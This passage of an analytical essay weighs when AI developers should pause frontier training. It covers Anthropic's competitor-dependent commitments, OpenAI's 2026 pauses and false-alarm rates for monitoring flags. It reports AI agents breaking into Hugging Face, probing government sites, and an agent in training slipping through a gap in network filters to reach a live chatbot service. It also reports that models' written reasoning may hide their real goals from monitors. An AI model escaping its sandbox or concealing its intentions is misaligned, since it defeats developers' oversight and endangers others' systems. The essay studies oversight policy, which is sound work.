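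Losing customers is a cost to the developer, but its rivals gain most of what it loses, so society's cost ratio should mostly exclude this cost. Without it, the threshold in the last row would be about 9%. A better reason for requiring stronger evidence is that one developer's pause averts less loss if someone else will soon build the same thing.

Anthropic's argument could lead to a more extreme result than any row in the table. If pausing alone made a catastrophe more likely, the averted loss would be negative, and even the strongest evidence of danger would not justify a lone pause. This would be the case if a careful developer, by staying at the frontier, reduced the risk from others by more than it added by building dangerous models and keeping up the competitive pressure. Nobody has measured either effect, and Anthropic profits if people accept its argument.

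A critic can also reply that every developer can reason this way, including the least careful. If all five believed they were in the last row, they would all continue at a 10% probability of danger, even though a joint pause would be worthwhile at 0.5%. Anthropic accepts that this is a collective action problem. It would prefer to solve it by having third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

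Until then, it has made some commitments that depend on its rivals:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay as needed to match their safeguards.
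- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires a delay when careless rivals are close behind, which is when competitive pressure is strongest. The first two also reverse the effect of uncertainty. In May 2025, Anthropic brought in safeguards because it did not know whether Opus 4 was dangerous, but under these two commitments it has no obligation to delay if it does not know enough about its competitors.

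Anthropic remains free to pause in any circumstances, and has said so explicitly since version 3.1. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the decision. It must also publish its reasoning about competitors, apart from any redactions. These rules make the argument harder to use casually, though everyone involved in the approval belongs to the company's own governance. A defender could add that a weaker promise a company will keep is better than an unconditional one it might abandon under pressure.

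### OpenAI's two pauses

Six months after Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI paused some of its work, and its main competitors did not join the pause. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Like Anthropic in 2025, OpenAI acted on the possibility that a model had reached a threshold.

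On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

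The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. Suppose 1% of top-priority flags are real, and staff can clear 90% of the false ones in time without ever clearing a real one. Out of 1,000 flags, they would pause for 10 real ones and 99 false ones, so about 91% of the pauses would be false alarms. That could still be a good policy, because stopping one training run for a few hours disrupts little compared with stopping all of them.

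A strict rule for responding to flags limits only some of the misses, because it can't help with a breach that raises no flag. The monitors partly rely on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research showing that this text doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI said it had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

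The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Its argument that training was safe had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

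Here a false assumption triggered the alarm, rather than a high test score. This kind of criterion needs no base rate or record of past catastrophes, because the developer only has to list the assumptions that safety depends on and stop when one fails. It works only for assumptions that someone has written down and can check. It also ignores how much harm each failure would do, so a developer with a long list of assumptions could face many expensive pauses over small faults.

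According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. That would extend the burden of proof from individual flags to whole training runs, again without specifying how convincing the evidence must be.

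OpenAI was the first to lose from these pauses, in time, computing power and market position, and such losses would normally lead a developer to set its criterion too high. OpenAI paused anyway, so it either thought the evidence was strong or thought another incident would harm it substantially. The August halt to training on its latest models lasted only two weeks, so it doesn't show that a developer would accept a year-long one. Both pauses are also hard to score as hits or false alarms, because OpenAI made stronger safeguards a condition of resuming.

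OpenAI's competitors had no obligation to follow its August pause. Anthropic said afterwards that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may be true, but a company that wanted to gain ground on a paused rival would say the same.

By November, OpenAI was making an argument similar to Anthropic's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that all developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people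 AI can get* that they didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

Altman and Brockman suggested a common indicator, *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A shared score would make it easier to see which developers had reached a given level. But perplexity measures general ability, and two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how dangerous they are and how well their developers control them. Altman and Brockman wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so someone would have to work out the perplexity at which monitoring begins to fail and how far before that point to set the alarm.
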